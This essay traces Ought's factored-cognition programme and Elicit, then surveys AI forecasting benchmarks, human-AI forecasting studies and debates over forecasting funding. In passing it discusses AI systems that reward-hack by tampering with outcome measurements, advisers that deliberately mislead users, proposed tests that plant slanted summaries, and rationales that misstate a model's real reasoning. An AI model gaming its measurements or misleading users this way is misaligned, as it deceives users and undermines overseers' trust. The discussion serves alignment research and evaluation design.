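Debate relies on an opponent to find the weak step in an argument. Ought, a non-profit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, tried to make each step small enough to check. In an early talk, Stuhlmüller said he wanted machine learning to help with open-ended questions, such as whether to have a medical procedure or what risks an AI system would pose. Developers didn't know how to train a model to answer such questions because the answers were hard to score.

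Ought's approach was factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into parts simple enough for people to check. Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session from August 2022, gives the example of whether a study was double-blind. That question splits into whether the participants knew which treatment they were getting and whether the researchers knew. The first part leads to whether there was a placebo, and eventually to whether a particular paragraph mentions one. A small model can answer that last question and point to the words it relied on, and a person can check the answer in seconds.

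At first nobody disputed that this was alignment research. In the 2020 Alignment Forum entry *Ought*, Pace calls the organization "an AI alignment research non-profit". Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, listed its $1,593,333 grant to Ought under risks from advanced AI (*Ought — General Support (2020)*).

Ought began with experiments in which people did the work that models would later do. It later said in the question-and-answer session that its findings had "seemed brittle" and had depended heavily on the task it chose. When an experiment failed, the researchers could not tell whether the cause was splitting the question or choosing the wrong kind of question.

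Critics on the Alignment Forum doubted the idea itself. People can divide some work into simple parts, as on an assembly line, but a single important problem that can't be divided could make the whole approach fail. One critic also worried that a long chain of helpers might pass along false messages. A helper near the bottom might ignore its task and report that the person at the top urgently needed to know something. If the message was gripping enough, each helper above would pass it on, whether or not it was true. A defender replied that human organisations fail largely because their members want different things, which copies of one well-meaning assistant would not. The critic had seen start-ups of about twenty well-intentioned people struggle to coordinate anyway.

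In 2022, Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* put the case more broadly. Developers can train an AI business adviser on outcomes, by rewarding decisions that turn out to make money, or on process, by rewarding decisions that look sound beforehand to a supervisor who has AI tools for examining them. Ought preferred process for two reasons: outcomes are not available for questions such as what a policy will do over thirty years, and a powerful system trained on outcomes will eventually find it easier to tamper with the measurements than to do what people want.

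When people asked whether Ought worked on alignment or on making AI useful for reasoning, the essay's answer was that the two were "fundamentally tied together". Once AI systems are good at gaming measurements, a developer who can only train on outcomes must either keep AI away from questions without clear outcomes or accept a dangerous system. Learning to supervise the steps would solve both problems.

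The argument works only if systems built from small steps can compete. Ought admitted that training the whole system on the final result almost always does better on any single measure, and that this approach had already become dominant in computer vision and language processing. One reader objected that anyone running a step-by-step system would face constant pressure to train it that way too. A supervisor can also approve a persuasive mistake at any step. Rahman and colleagues' judges often approved such mistakes when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer.

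### From research programme to company

Ought built Elicit, an assistant for researchers, to test its ideas on real work. Elicit's first main job was reviewing scientific literature, which it split into about ten smaller tasks, such as finding papers, summarising what each abstract says about the user's question and looking for published criticism. According to an OECD chapter, Elicit could also follow references from papers the user had selected and find later papers that cited them.

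Some people who admired Elicit could not see what it had to do with alignment. A co-founder of Ought gave two reasons. First, Elicit tested whether a system built from checkable steps could perform as well as one trained as a whole, which would help developers build safer AI. Second, it would make AI more useful for policy and other work that lacks quick feedback. The first reason supports calling Elicit alignment research, though it depends on what Ought learned from building the tool. A rival could have sold researchers an equally good assistant trained entirely on outcomes, and its users might not have noticed the difference. The second reason is the argument for differential development, and it would apply to almost any good reasoning tool.

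A reader of Ought's summary of its work raised the capabilities objection, fearing that Elicit would help AI developers more than safety researchers and make careless companies and armed forces more competent. Ought replied that if Elicit was useful enough to speed up AI research, it would be just as useful for safety research, and that careless people would notice more unintended consequences if they reasoned better. But if many more people work on capabilities than on safety, an equally useful tool could still help capabilities more. Ought said it would concentrate on safety researchers but admitted that it was "not doing this very well". At the time, one user found Elicit far more helpful for general machine learning than for alignment, partly because it did not cover the forums where alignment researchers publish much of their work.

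In the question-and-answer session, somebody asked why a system that could plan through vague, complicated problems wouldn't "kill us all". Ought answered that for an AI as generally capable as people, there was little difference between giving advice and taking action, so its case for safety rested on small, checkable parts rather than on the fact that Elicit only gave advice. Goldhaber's plan gets some of its safety from advisers that have no power to act, and in Ought's view that protection would shrink as the advisers improved.

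Ought also thought about how Elicit might mislead people. To keep users from finding only studies that supported their beliefs, Elicit showed criticisms alongside each paper and did not rank papers higher for being widely cited. But Ought estimated that about 10% of Elicit's one-sentence summaries misrepresented the paper, a rate it called unacceptable.

A user who catches those errors is much safer than one who doesn't, but Ought measured use and satisfaction instead. Ought's *Elicit*, a plan from April 2022, reports that 60% of Elicit's monthly users had used it before, and that 45% of survey respondents would be "very disappointed" to lose it, compared with the 40% that technology companies aim for. By August, about 10,000 people were using it each month, and users said it saved them an hour or two a week. These are good results for a young product, but they don't show whether people reasoned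 better.

Ought knew this, and in its plan it proposed a randomised trial, a comparison of literature reviews by people with different levels of expertise, and a prototype of debate for scientific claims. It also noted that helping novices reach experts' conclusions could show researchers how people might supervise advanced AI. In August, Ought was still saying it would probably run a formal trial "at some point".

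In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that Elicit had become a separate public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Ought sold Elicit the intellectual property, transferred most of its staff, and kept a share in the company. Three independent directors, including Paul Christiano, made the decision. Ought argued that Elicit could now raise the money to grow, and Ought's *Updates* put Elicit's venture funding at $9 million. A year earlier, Ought had said that balancing research against product needs would probably be harder for a for-profit company. Elicit kept Ought's mission of helping people find good answers, but its investors had reason to care most about whether customers would pay.

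### Testing for help and testing for deception

An experiment in which a hundred doctors use Elicit to answer questions from the medical literature could serve either product development or alignment research. A product team would record how long the doctors took, how many answers they got right and whether they wanted to keep the tool. An alignment researcher would secretly alter some of Elicit's summaries to favour one drug, then count how many doctors noticed. Few customers would ask for this second version, but it counts as alignment research because it tests whether people can catch an AI system that misleads them.

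The two tests can favour different designs, and Rahman and colleagues' results show by how much. Their single adviser was wrong about half the time because they had arranged it that way, whereas a commercial assistant might be right 90% of the time. If people responded to that assistant as the judges responded to the adviser, they would be right 84% of the time when it was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy would be

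0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.79

Debate gave only 70% accuracy. A company that cared about average accuracy would therefore drop debate once its assistant was right more than about 70% of the time, and most of its customers would get better answers. But when the assistant set out to mislead them, customers would be right only 37% of the time, whereas they might still reach 70% if an honest opponent argued against it.

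A funder who supports a reasoning tool from an alignment budget should care most about the gap between 37% and 70%. The funder can ask a grant recipient to measure this gap by planting errors.

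## AI forecasters and the people who use them

Ought could not easily show that Elicit improved its users' reasoning, because it had no set of correct answers to compare with theirs. Builders of forecasting tools only have to wait until the predicted events happen or fail to happen, and can then check how accurate their users' forecasts were.

Coefficient Giving contrasts judgmental forecasting with weather forecasting, which relies on large sets of structured data. It considers judgmental forecasting necessary for untested technologies and for disasters that have never happened, such as nuclear war. AI systems have become very good at judgmental forecasting, but researchers know much less about how these systems affect the people who use them, a subject that *Programming Prescience* (2026) calls understudied.

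### From a question to a probability

An AI forecaster usually consists of one or more language models inside a program that looks up evidence and combines the answers. Suppose that on 1 January somebody asks whether two countries will sign a trade agreement by 31 March. A typical system would work roughly like this:

1. It reads the rules for what counts as signing, and splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether the negotiators have set a date.
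2. It searches news and official websites for each of these and keeps what is recent and relevant.
3. It looks for a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. Perhaps one in five negotiations at this stage led to a signature within three months.
4. It adjusts for the details of the case, such as a summit planned for March, and arrives at 35%.
5. It repeats the work several times, or with different models, and gets 25%, 35% and 50%.
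6. It combines these by taking the middle one, or has another model weigh the arguments behind them.
7. It calibrates the result, which means correcting for past bias. If only 30% of the events it used to call 35% likely happened, it lowers the forecast to 30%.

The company Cassi AI built a system that follows much of this plan, including the smaller questions, the filtered search and the final model that reads the other models' reasoning. Simpler systems can do well too. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs bots that give a model a summary of the news and a short set of instructions. The model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each answer could come about. The instructions also include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

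### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the one that Rahman and colleagues used. For a yes/no question it is

(*p* − outcome)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Lower scores are better, and researchers average the scores over many questions.

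Under this formula, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Claiming certainty would raise the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25.

Forecasting systems make several estimates because averaging them can reduce error. Suppose three models give an event probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the event happens. Their squared errors average 0.087, but the squared error of their average forecast, 0.73, is 0.071. The improvement comes entirely from the differences between the forecasts, so averaging three identical forecasts would not help. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others'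 can improve the combined forecast more than a stronger one who repeats the others' errors.

A forecasting score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example that correctly predicting every sunrise would impress nobody. Researchers therefore compare AI systems with people, especially superforecasters, whose forecasts have been exceptionally accurate in past tournaments.

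### Accuracy in late 2026

AI forecasters improved quickly from a weak start. In a live tournament in 2023, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering 50% to every question. A year later, Halawi and colleagues built a system that combined news searches with structured reasoning and came close to the accuracy of a human crowd, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). On ForecastBench, which tests predictions of future events, the best models of that period scored about 0.122, where lower is better. The general public scored 0.121 and superforecasters scored 0.096.

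In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced that the gap had probably closed (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). It could not distinguish the superforecasters from Cassi's system or from entries by xAI and Google DeepMind. The evidence for parity was strongest for Cassi's system, with a p-value of 0.41, which means that chance could easily explain the difference. The p-values for the others were between 0.14 and 0.16.

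Half of ForecastBench's questions come from databases of figures such as share prices and conflict deaths, where AI's speed at looking up data helps. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often need judgement about one-off events. ForecastBench now uses a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. As of 11 August 2026, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on the market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6.

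That comparison is weaker than it looks. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the August figure is based on 57 market questions that had since resolved and, for the other half of the test, 521 database questions. The AI systems answered different questions, so the Institute has to adjust for difficulty. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that, in a 50-question tournament, a noticeably noisy forecaster would beat a perfect one by luck 24% of the time.

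Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, even though teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the market's price for each market question, which is in effect a crowd's forecast. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, matched those prices almost exactly. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that submitting the price unchanged would score 70.93. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the prices supplied to them. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 68.1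 with the price and only 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%.

Even a system that copied the newer price on the day forecasts were due would have scored only about 72.3, so copying alone does not explain Cassi's result. The superforecasters also saw the price, and some wrote that they relied on it. Still, most entries' scores on these questions are poor evidence that a model can forecast by itself.

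Metaculus runs a fairer comparison, because people and bots answer the same questions at the same time and the bots can't see the people's forecasts. Each season it sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
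| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 |

The first four margins come from Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*. The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, and its margin follows from the reported p-value of 0.935. In spring, the bots answered 297 questions and the Pros answered 99 of them. The Pros did better on 64% of those 99, but the bots tended to win by more when they won.

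Individual Pros are still ahead of individual bots. In summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.1, presumably because the harm from the many weak bots outweighed the benefit of more opinions.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, in August 2026. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. Together, the tests show that the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within months, which was clearly not the case in 2025.

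### Leaked answers and distant events

Past-casting tests a system on events that have already happened, so researchers don't have to wait for the outcomes, but the system may have access to the answers. For example, if researchers ask whether a minister under pressure in May 2025 would resign by the end of June, the model's training data may include reports of the resignation, or its search may find an article dated May that the newspaper updated in July.

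To keep newer articles from revealing the answer, Halawi and colleagues let their system search only a few websites with reliable dates, which cut it off from most of the web. In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests checking whether a page appears in older copies of the web, and notes that the method need not be perfect. Mistaking an old article for a new one only deprives the model of some evidence, whereas mistaking a new one for an old one can reveal the answer.

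Asking about future events avoids leakage, but developers must wait for the outcomes, so they have little to train on for events more than a year away. A company that writes a thousand questions about next week can score the model's answers by the week after. If the questions are about 2031, it can't score them until then, when the model will be obsolete. Old questions help only if the company has trained a model entirely on text from before the events.

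For these distant questions, Finnveden expects developers to rely on human feedback about which forecasts seem well reasoned. This brings back the problem that debate was meant to solve.

The questions that matter most for decisions about AI are often about the distant future, and many are hard in other ways. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists three kinds of question that AI forecasters have not yet been shown to answer well, including conditional and causal ones. A conditional question is about how likely one event is if another happens, such as an accident if a country relaxes its safety rules. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. A causal question is about whether the relaxed rules would cause the accident or merely tend to come before it. The Institute plans to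 study causal questions with a computer strategy game, because researchers can replay it with one decision changed.

The third kind concerns the progress of AI itself, which both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI had solved one by November. A government that trusted these forecasters because of their record on elections would have been badly unprepared.

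### What people add to the AI's forecast

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) is the main randomised study of people forecasting with AI. In it, 991 people recruited online answered six questions about future events and could consult an AI assistant whenever they liked. One group's assistant was told to reason like a superforecaster, and another's was told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group's assistant was a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

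People with either advanced assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. One question had an outsized effect on the results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

Surprisingly, even an assistant designed to give bad advice helped. People may have noticed its overconfidence and used only its facts, which would show good judgement. Or they may have copied its numbers, which were still better than their own guesses, and that would suggest epistemic dependence. The study doesn't show which happened. The control group also had a weaker model, so part of the gain may have come from having a better one.

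Schoenegger and colleagues worried that people who consulted the same assistant would all make the same forecast, which would remove the advantage of averaging a crowd's forecasts. They found no consistent evidence of this, or that weaker forecasters gained more from the assistant than stronger ones.

The study compared people who had good assistants with people who had a poor one, so it can't show whether the people improved on the AI's own forecasts. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) compared people using AI with AI alone, in a small pilot with 78 people in teams of three. Each team answered ten questions from a set of 30 Polymarket prediction-market questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Some teams had no AI, and the others had one of four language models. Everyone entered their own forecast, and Ming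 later grouped the people who had AI by how they had used it.

| Forecaster | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | – | 0.035 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |

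The people with AI averaged about 0.136, weighted by group size. They did only slightly better than people without AI and much worse than the AI alone. Those who used it to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to reinforce their opinions when they should have been testing those opinions.

The nine people who reasoned with the AI did better than any of the four models alone, though on average not quite as well as the market. They scored higher than the other AI users on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing things from other people's point of view. Intelligence predicted accuracy among people without AI but not among those with it.

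The results are striking, but they come from very few people. Teammates worked together, so nine forecasters amount to fewer than nine independent tests, and different teams had different questions. Since Ming chose the categories after watching people work, the pilot can't show that someone who switched to the best style would do as well. It also doesn't explain why people who mostly adopted the AI's answers scored 0.104, when they should have scored about 0.055. Ming describes the findings as preliminary and is planning a larger trial.

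The scores do show how hard it is for people to improve on a better forecaster. Suppose someone averages her own forecast with the AI's on every question. The result scores the average of their two Brier scores, minus a quarter of the average squared gap between their forecasts. With Ming's figures of 0.147 for an unaided person and 0.055 for the AI, the average of the two beats the AI only if

gap² ÷ 4 > (0.147 − 0.055) ÷ 2

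so the two forecasts would typically have to differ by more than 43 percentage points. People and AI systems that read the same news seldom disagree that much. She could still help by giving her own view much less weight, or by changing the AI's forecast only when she knows something that it missed.

Good Judgment describes cases in which human judgement helped. It reports that the *Financial Times* compared an AI forecaster, the market and superforecasters on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, and that the AI only matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while the AI's estimate had fluctuated below 90%, and the Fed did cut rates. One correct forecast proves little, especially when the company that sells the forecasts chose the example, but it fits the idea that people help most where they have good reason to disagree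 with the AI's sources.

To keep people thinking, Ming also had another 30 people work with the weakest kind of model, retrained to ask questions and never give an answer. Those who would probably have copied an answer scored 0.149, no better than people without AI. Nine of the 30 reasoned back and forth with the model, compared with 9 of 42 in the main groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Users rated the tool between 1 and 2 out of 10. Hints protected the Turkish students' learning, but a forecaster who wants a number by the end of the day is unlikely to tolerate a tool that doesn't provide one.

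Neither study took the AI away afterwards or measured whether people could tell a sound forecast from a slanted one. The overconfident assistant came closest to such a test, but its mistakes did not all favour one conclusion. An outsider could cause mistakes that do, since *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) reports that a single fake news article can change AI systems' forecasts. The evidence so far supports the claim that AI makes people's forecasts more accurate, but there is almost no evidence on whether it makes people better judges of forecasts.

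### A number without reasons

Someone who receives only a probability, such as 12%, has no reasoning to check. A single outcome can hardly show that the forecast was wrong, since events with a 12% chance happen fairly often. The user has to rely on the system's track record, which can hide bias on a small set of questions. Suppose a system has an average error score of 0.08 over 500 questions, and its owner then distorts the ten forecasts that affect their business, raising the average error on those ten to 0.40. The overall score worsens only to about 0.086, a change users would probably not notice. Giving users only a number therefore makes them more dependent on the forecaster, even if it is usually accurate.

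A written rationale gives users something to question. According to its rationale for one forecast in the *Financial Times* test, the AI had relied heavily on trackers of market prices, so a reader could see that it offered no independent check on the market. De Neufville argues, more practically, that people making decisions need to know why an event is likely and what would make it less likely.

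A rationale is useful only if it describes what produced the forecast, and a model can write a persuasive explanation for a number it reached in some other way. Coefficient Giving proposed testing for this by asking the model which factor decided its answer, changing that factor, and seeing whether the answer changes. Even an accurate rationale may persuade people more than it should. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, conversations with a single adviser made judges more confident and slightly less accurate.

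Explicit models are easier to check than prose. Suppose an AI says that a bill has a 50% chance of leaving committee, then a 40% chance of passing both chambers, then a 60% chance of being signed by the president, which gives it a 12% chance of becoming law. A legislator who knows that the president has privately promised to sign can raise the last figure to 95% and get 19%. She doesn't have to redo the other estimates, and if the AI had slanted one of the steps, she would know where to look.

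The program SquiggleAI already writes models of this kind. They can mislead by leaving out a possibility, such as the chance that legislators attach the text to a different bill. A user who is busy adjusting three numbers may not ask about a missing fourth. Researchers could easily test whether people catch more errors with a model than with a rationale or a bare number. They could show three groups the same flawed forecast, each in a different form, and count how many people in each group object.

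### Why the capabilities label fits best

The most scalable way to build a better forecaster is to have AI write the questions and score the forecasts, which produces far more questions than human forecasting sites offer. One model writes questions about the next day's events based on today's news. Other models make forecasts, and another scores them using the next day's news. Training then rewards whatever reasoning led to good scores.

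Good Judgment reports in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that in its trial runs, AI systems wrote ambiguous forecasting questions and relied on data that didn't exist. Better models will probably fix these problems, and companies could then train models to predict events in politics, business and war much as they now train them on code. They could build the resulting forecasting skill directly into AI agents.

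AI companies are already interested in forecasting. xAI and Google DeepMind, which build general models, have entered ForecastBench, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) cites work by the AI company Thinking Machines on training language models to predict world events. Of the three labels, "capabilities" therefore fits AI forecasting best, whatever the builders intend, because the training data can also be used for tools other than forecasters.

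The harm may be small. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasters. If so, specialised projects bring progress forward only by months, which limits both the harm and the good they can do.

The label would fit less well if a project built only scaffolding, such as a program that searches or combines existing models' forecasts better. It would also fit less well if the project kept its automatically written questions private and used them only for tests, though any prominent test gives companies a reason to train for it.

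Researchers could also test the capabilities objection by training one copy of a model on forecasting questions and another on an equal amount of ordinary material, then comparing them at coding, planning and AI research. If the first copy were better only at forecasting, the objection would be much weaker.

A project could also be classified differently if it focused on the people who use forecasts. A free forecasting service for town councils, built on existing models, would be civic technology. A study that deliberately included slanted forecasts and measured which kinds of explanation helped people catch them would be alignment research, and it could use existing forecasters.

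## Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund and its closure

Until February 2026, Coefficient Giving invited researchers to apply for funding, including for studies of how people use forecasts. It planned to give away $8–10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. The money was for AI forecasting and what the funder called sound reasoning. The funder was more confident about forecasting and expected to support more projects there, though it said it might change its mind.

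Under sound reasoning, it wanted tests of AI models and tools for people. One test would check whether a model can spot false claims in a text written to mislead. Others would check whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and whether its answers shift when someone rewords a question to hint at a political view. The tools included fact-checkers, argument analysers and "arbitrators", which help opponents understand each other. An arbitrator might read a debate between two economists and suggest a bet that would show which was right.

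The call also invited experiments on how much better informed people are after talking to an AI model. Such experiments would expose a model that misinforms its users but wouldn't show whether people can judge for themselves.

The programme included both alignment research, such as tests of models' honesty, and civic technology, such as public fact-checkers. Some of the forecasting work was closer to capabilities research, but the funder thought the risk this posed was small.

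Coefficient Giving considered whether anyone would act on the forecasts. It noted that when a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, most people have no reason to do anything differently. It preferred conditional forecasts, such as what emissions would be under a particular carbon tax. Applicants could also strengthen a proposal by showing that they had worked with important decision-makers, or that such people wanted the product. But this was one of two criteria that the funder said a successful proposal need not meet. This allowed for unusual applicants, but it also meant that a project could win a grant even if nobody planned to use the result.

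### How the fund closed

Applications closed on 6 February. On 25 February Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It said it would still evaluate the proposals it had received but expected to fund fewer projects than planned. By 30 March the fund was inactive, though Coefficient Giving says it continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

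Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the closure in either notice and did not say which proposals it had chosen. On 19 March, CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington, advertised another Coefficient Giving call, for courses, fellowships and conferences, which still covered forecasting and "AI for epistemics" (*Coefficient Giving*, 2026). Some existing recipients lost support. Sempere (2026), in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, told readers of a forecasting newsletter that a grant related to the newsletter would not continue.

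### The case that forecasting is overrated

A long-running argument about such grants intensified in 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good with one's time and money. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) is by a forecaster who spent about a year ranked first on the prediction market Manifold. The author estimates that funders in the movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and that people have put thousands of working years into it, but sees hardly any cases in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. Other causes the movement supports have produced results such as hens freed from cages or some 200,000 people saved from malaria.

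The post's explanation is that enthusiasts started with a tool and then looked for a problem it could solve. Forecasting is also fun and lets people prove they were right, so they can mistake a hobby for useful work. The author adds that if forecasts were so useful, most of the money would go to teams answering important questions, but funders have mostly paid for platforms and software.

The $100 million is a rough total. In the comments on the post, the head of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting to organisations, pointed out that the centre had not received the millions the author attributed to it. Most of the money went to forecasting by people, so the post is only indirect evidence about AI tools. It is still relevant because human forecasters have offered governments good probabilities for years, and builders of AI forecasters hope to sell much the same thing.

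A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge thought it was too early to say that the work had failed, but shared some of the author's doubts. The grantmaker argued that further gains in precision are probably not worth funding, because no important institution would know how to respond differently to a forecast of 65% than to one of 63%.

Some simple arithmetic shows why accuracy and usefulness come apart. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent an accident costing $200 million. It is worth buying if the chance of the accident is above 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. An official who thinks the chance is 12% will buy it. If an excellent forecaster then tells her that the chance is really 8%, she will still buy it, so the forecast has gained her nothing. An official who had thought the chance was 3% would change his mind, and would be better off on average by

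0.08 × $200 million − $10 million = $6 million

A forecasting tournament would give the 8% forecast the same score in both cases.

### The reply from the Forecasting Research Institute

Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, replied in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated* (2026). He says the institute has influenced AI companies' scaling policies, which are the companies' own rules for what safeguards they need as their models become more capable. He says it has also advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British agencies, but he notes that it can share few details about any of this work.

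This may all be true. An official who takes advice on biological weapons has good reason not to publicise it. But outsiders can't distinguish confidential influence from no influence. The post's author offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and look at the evidence, which seems sensible. An independent reviewer could examine a sample of cases and publish only how many decisions had changed. So far the institute has mainly shared its cases with its funders, who assess them.

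The public evidence is mostly citations. Rosenberg notes that the International AI Safety Report, several newspapers, and well-known economists and philosophers have cited the forecasts. These citations show that people have noticed the forecasts, but a government report can cite a forecast to support a decision its writers had already made.

In one case, a forecast did affect where money went. In a tournament on existential risk, the institute's forecasters predicted that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks. This helped persuade Coefficient Giving to ask for proposals for better ones, and its public write-up cites the tournament. However, Coefficient Giving was unusually receptive. It already used forecasts to check its own judgement about grants and had commissioned research from the institute, so it was much easier to persuade than a finance ministry would be.

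Rosenberg argues that forecasting should be compared with think tanks and organisations that collect public data, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to measure. The post's author answered that this is no reason to fund forecasting over other work with diffuse benefits. That seems right, because the comparison explains why proof is scarce but doesn't help a funder choose between forecasting and a think tank.

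Rosenberg also admits that experts and superforecasters often underestimate AI progress, and that their forecasts would be more useful alongside detailed research reports, which often don't exist. He says it is still hard to fit forecasts about possible policies to what decision-makers need, and he has "a lot of genuine uncertainty" about whether the research will do enough good.

The tendency to underestimate AI is a particular problem if the institute is as influential as he says. One commenter noted that superforecasters in the tournament had put the chance of AI causing human extinction at only 1%, and suspected that the institute's advice had made companies' policies worse. Rosenberg replied that its work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. Their agreement is only partly reassuring, because the two groups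 have also made the same mistake about AI progress.

### Which budget the work should compete in

Another commenter wrote that Rosenberg's reply would be "mostly empty" without its arguments about AI. The commenter concluded that the institute's forecasting should perhaps count as a branch of AI safety, and would then have to meet a higher standard because it would be competing with everything else an AI safety budget could fund.

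Rosenberg broadly agreed about the comparison. Most of the institute's money had gone to forecasts about AI or to automating forecasting. He wanted "AI measurement" to be a recognised funding area alongside AI governance and technical safety research, since people in both need to know how fast AI is advancing and how well safeguards work. He also agreed that it isn't enough to say forecasts have influenced a policy.

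A funder that treats forecasting as a separate area still has to compare it with other uses of the money. Suppose a funder gives $100 million a year to AI safety. If forecasts guide a tenth of its grants and make those grants 20% more effective, they are worth as much to it as an extra $2 million of grants. Spending $500,000 on them would then be an excellent investment. If equally accurate forecasts guide only a hundredth of its grants, they are worth $200,000, and the funder would have done better to spend the $500,000 on safety research.

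Funders have already moved towards the commenter's position. Applicants for grants from Navigating Transformative AI presumably compete with other AI projects. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a new fund that concentrates on technical AI safety and governance and treats forecasting as a supporting field. These priorities should favour forecasts that bear directly on AI policy, and experiments on whether people can catch a misleading AI adviser. General tools will probably be harder to fund, since a fact-checker for judges might be worth building without being the best use of an AI safety budget.

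### Why officials ignore good forecasts

The head of the Swift Centre, a former British Treasury official, agrees with much of the criticism but blames the way people have promoted forecasting. The official's *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* argues that senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, and that forecasters give them precise answers to questions they never asked. People building AI forecasting tools, some of them in government, likewise reported that once their tools worked fairly well, users mainly wanted help finding the right questions.

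Even a relevant forecast may never reach the person in charge. A minister's private office is likely to send back a document with a bare percentage in it as too technical, and some ministers the author worked for couldn't read a graph properly. The training team for Britain's 50,000 policy officials wanted workshops, but the author could not raise money for them. The author clearly stands to gain from more funding for such workshops, but has also seen the process from inside.

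*Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* argues that most of a forecast's value comes from the discussion it provokes. In an ordinary meeting, two officials can both call a crisis "likely" and never discover that one means 50% and the other 90%. Once they write down numbers, they have to explain the difference. The Founders Pledge grantmaker heard something similar when investigating a grant to a security think tank. Almost everyone interviewed saw good forecasts as a by-product of a process that made people ask better questions and discuss their disagreements openly.

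If they are right, an AI forecaster could give a more accurate forecast and still remove most of the benefit, because officials who are handed a probability of 70% have no need to discover that they disagree. Making their own forecasts in a workshop might better prepare them to judge the next crisis, even if those forecasts are less accurate. This view rests on practitioners' impressions rather than experiments, but developers could easily act on it by having the tool collect each official's estimate before showing its own.

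### Whether AI forecasts will spread faster

Finnveden, in an essay for Forethought, is more hopeful about adoption. He thinks human forecasting has spread slowly partly because professionals take a long time to change their habits, and he expects AI to face less resistance. He points to AI developers' habit of scoring everything and to the many other advantages AI will eventually have over human experts, which will give institutions strong reasons to switch.

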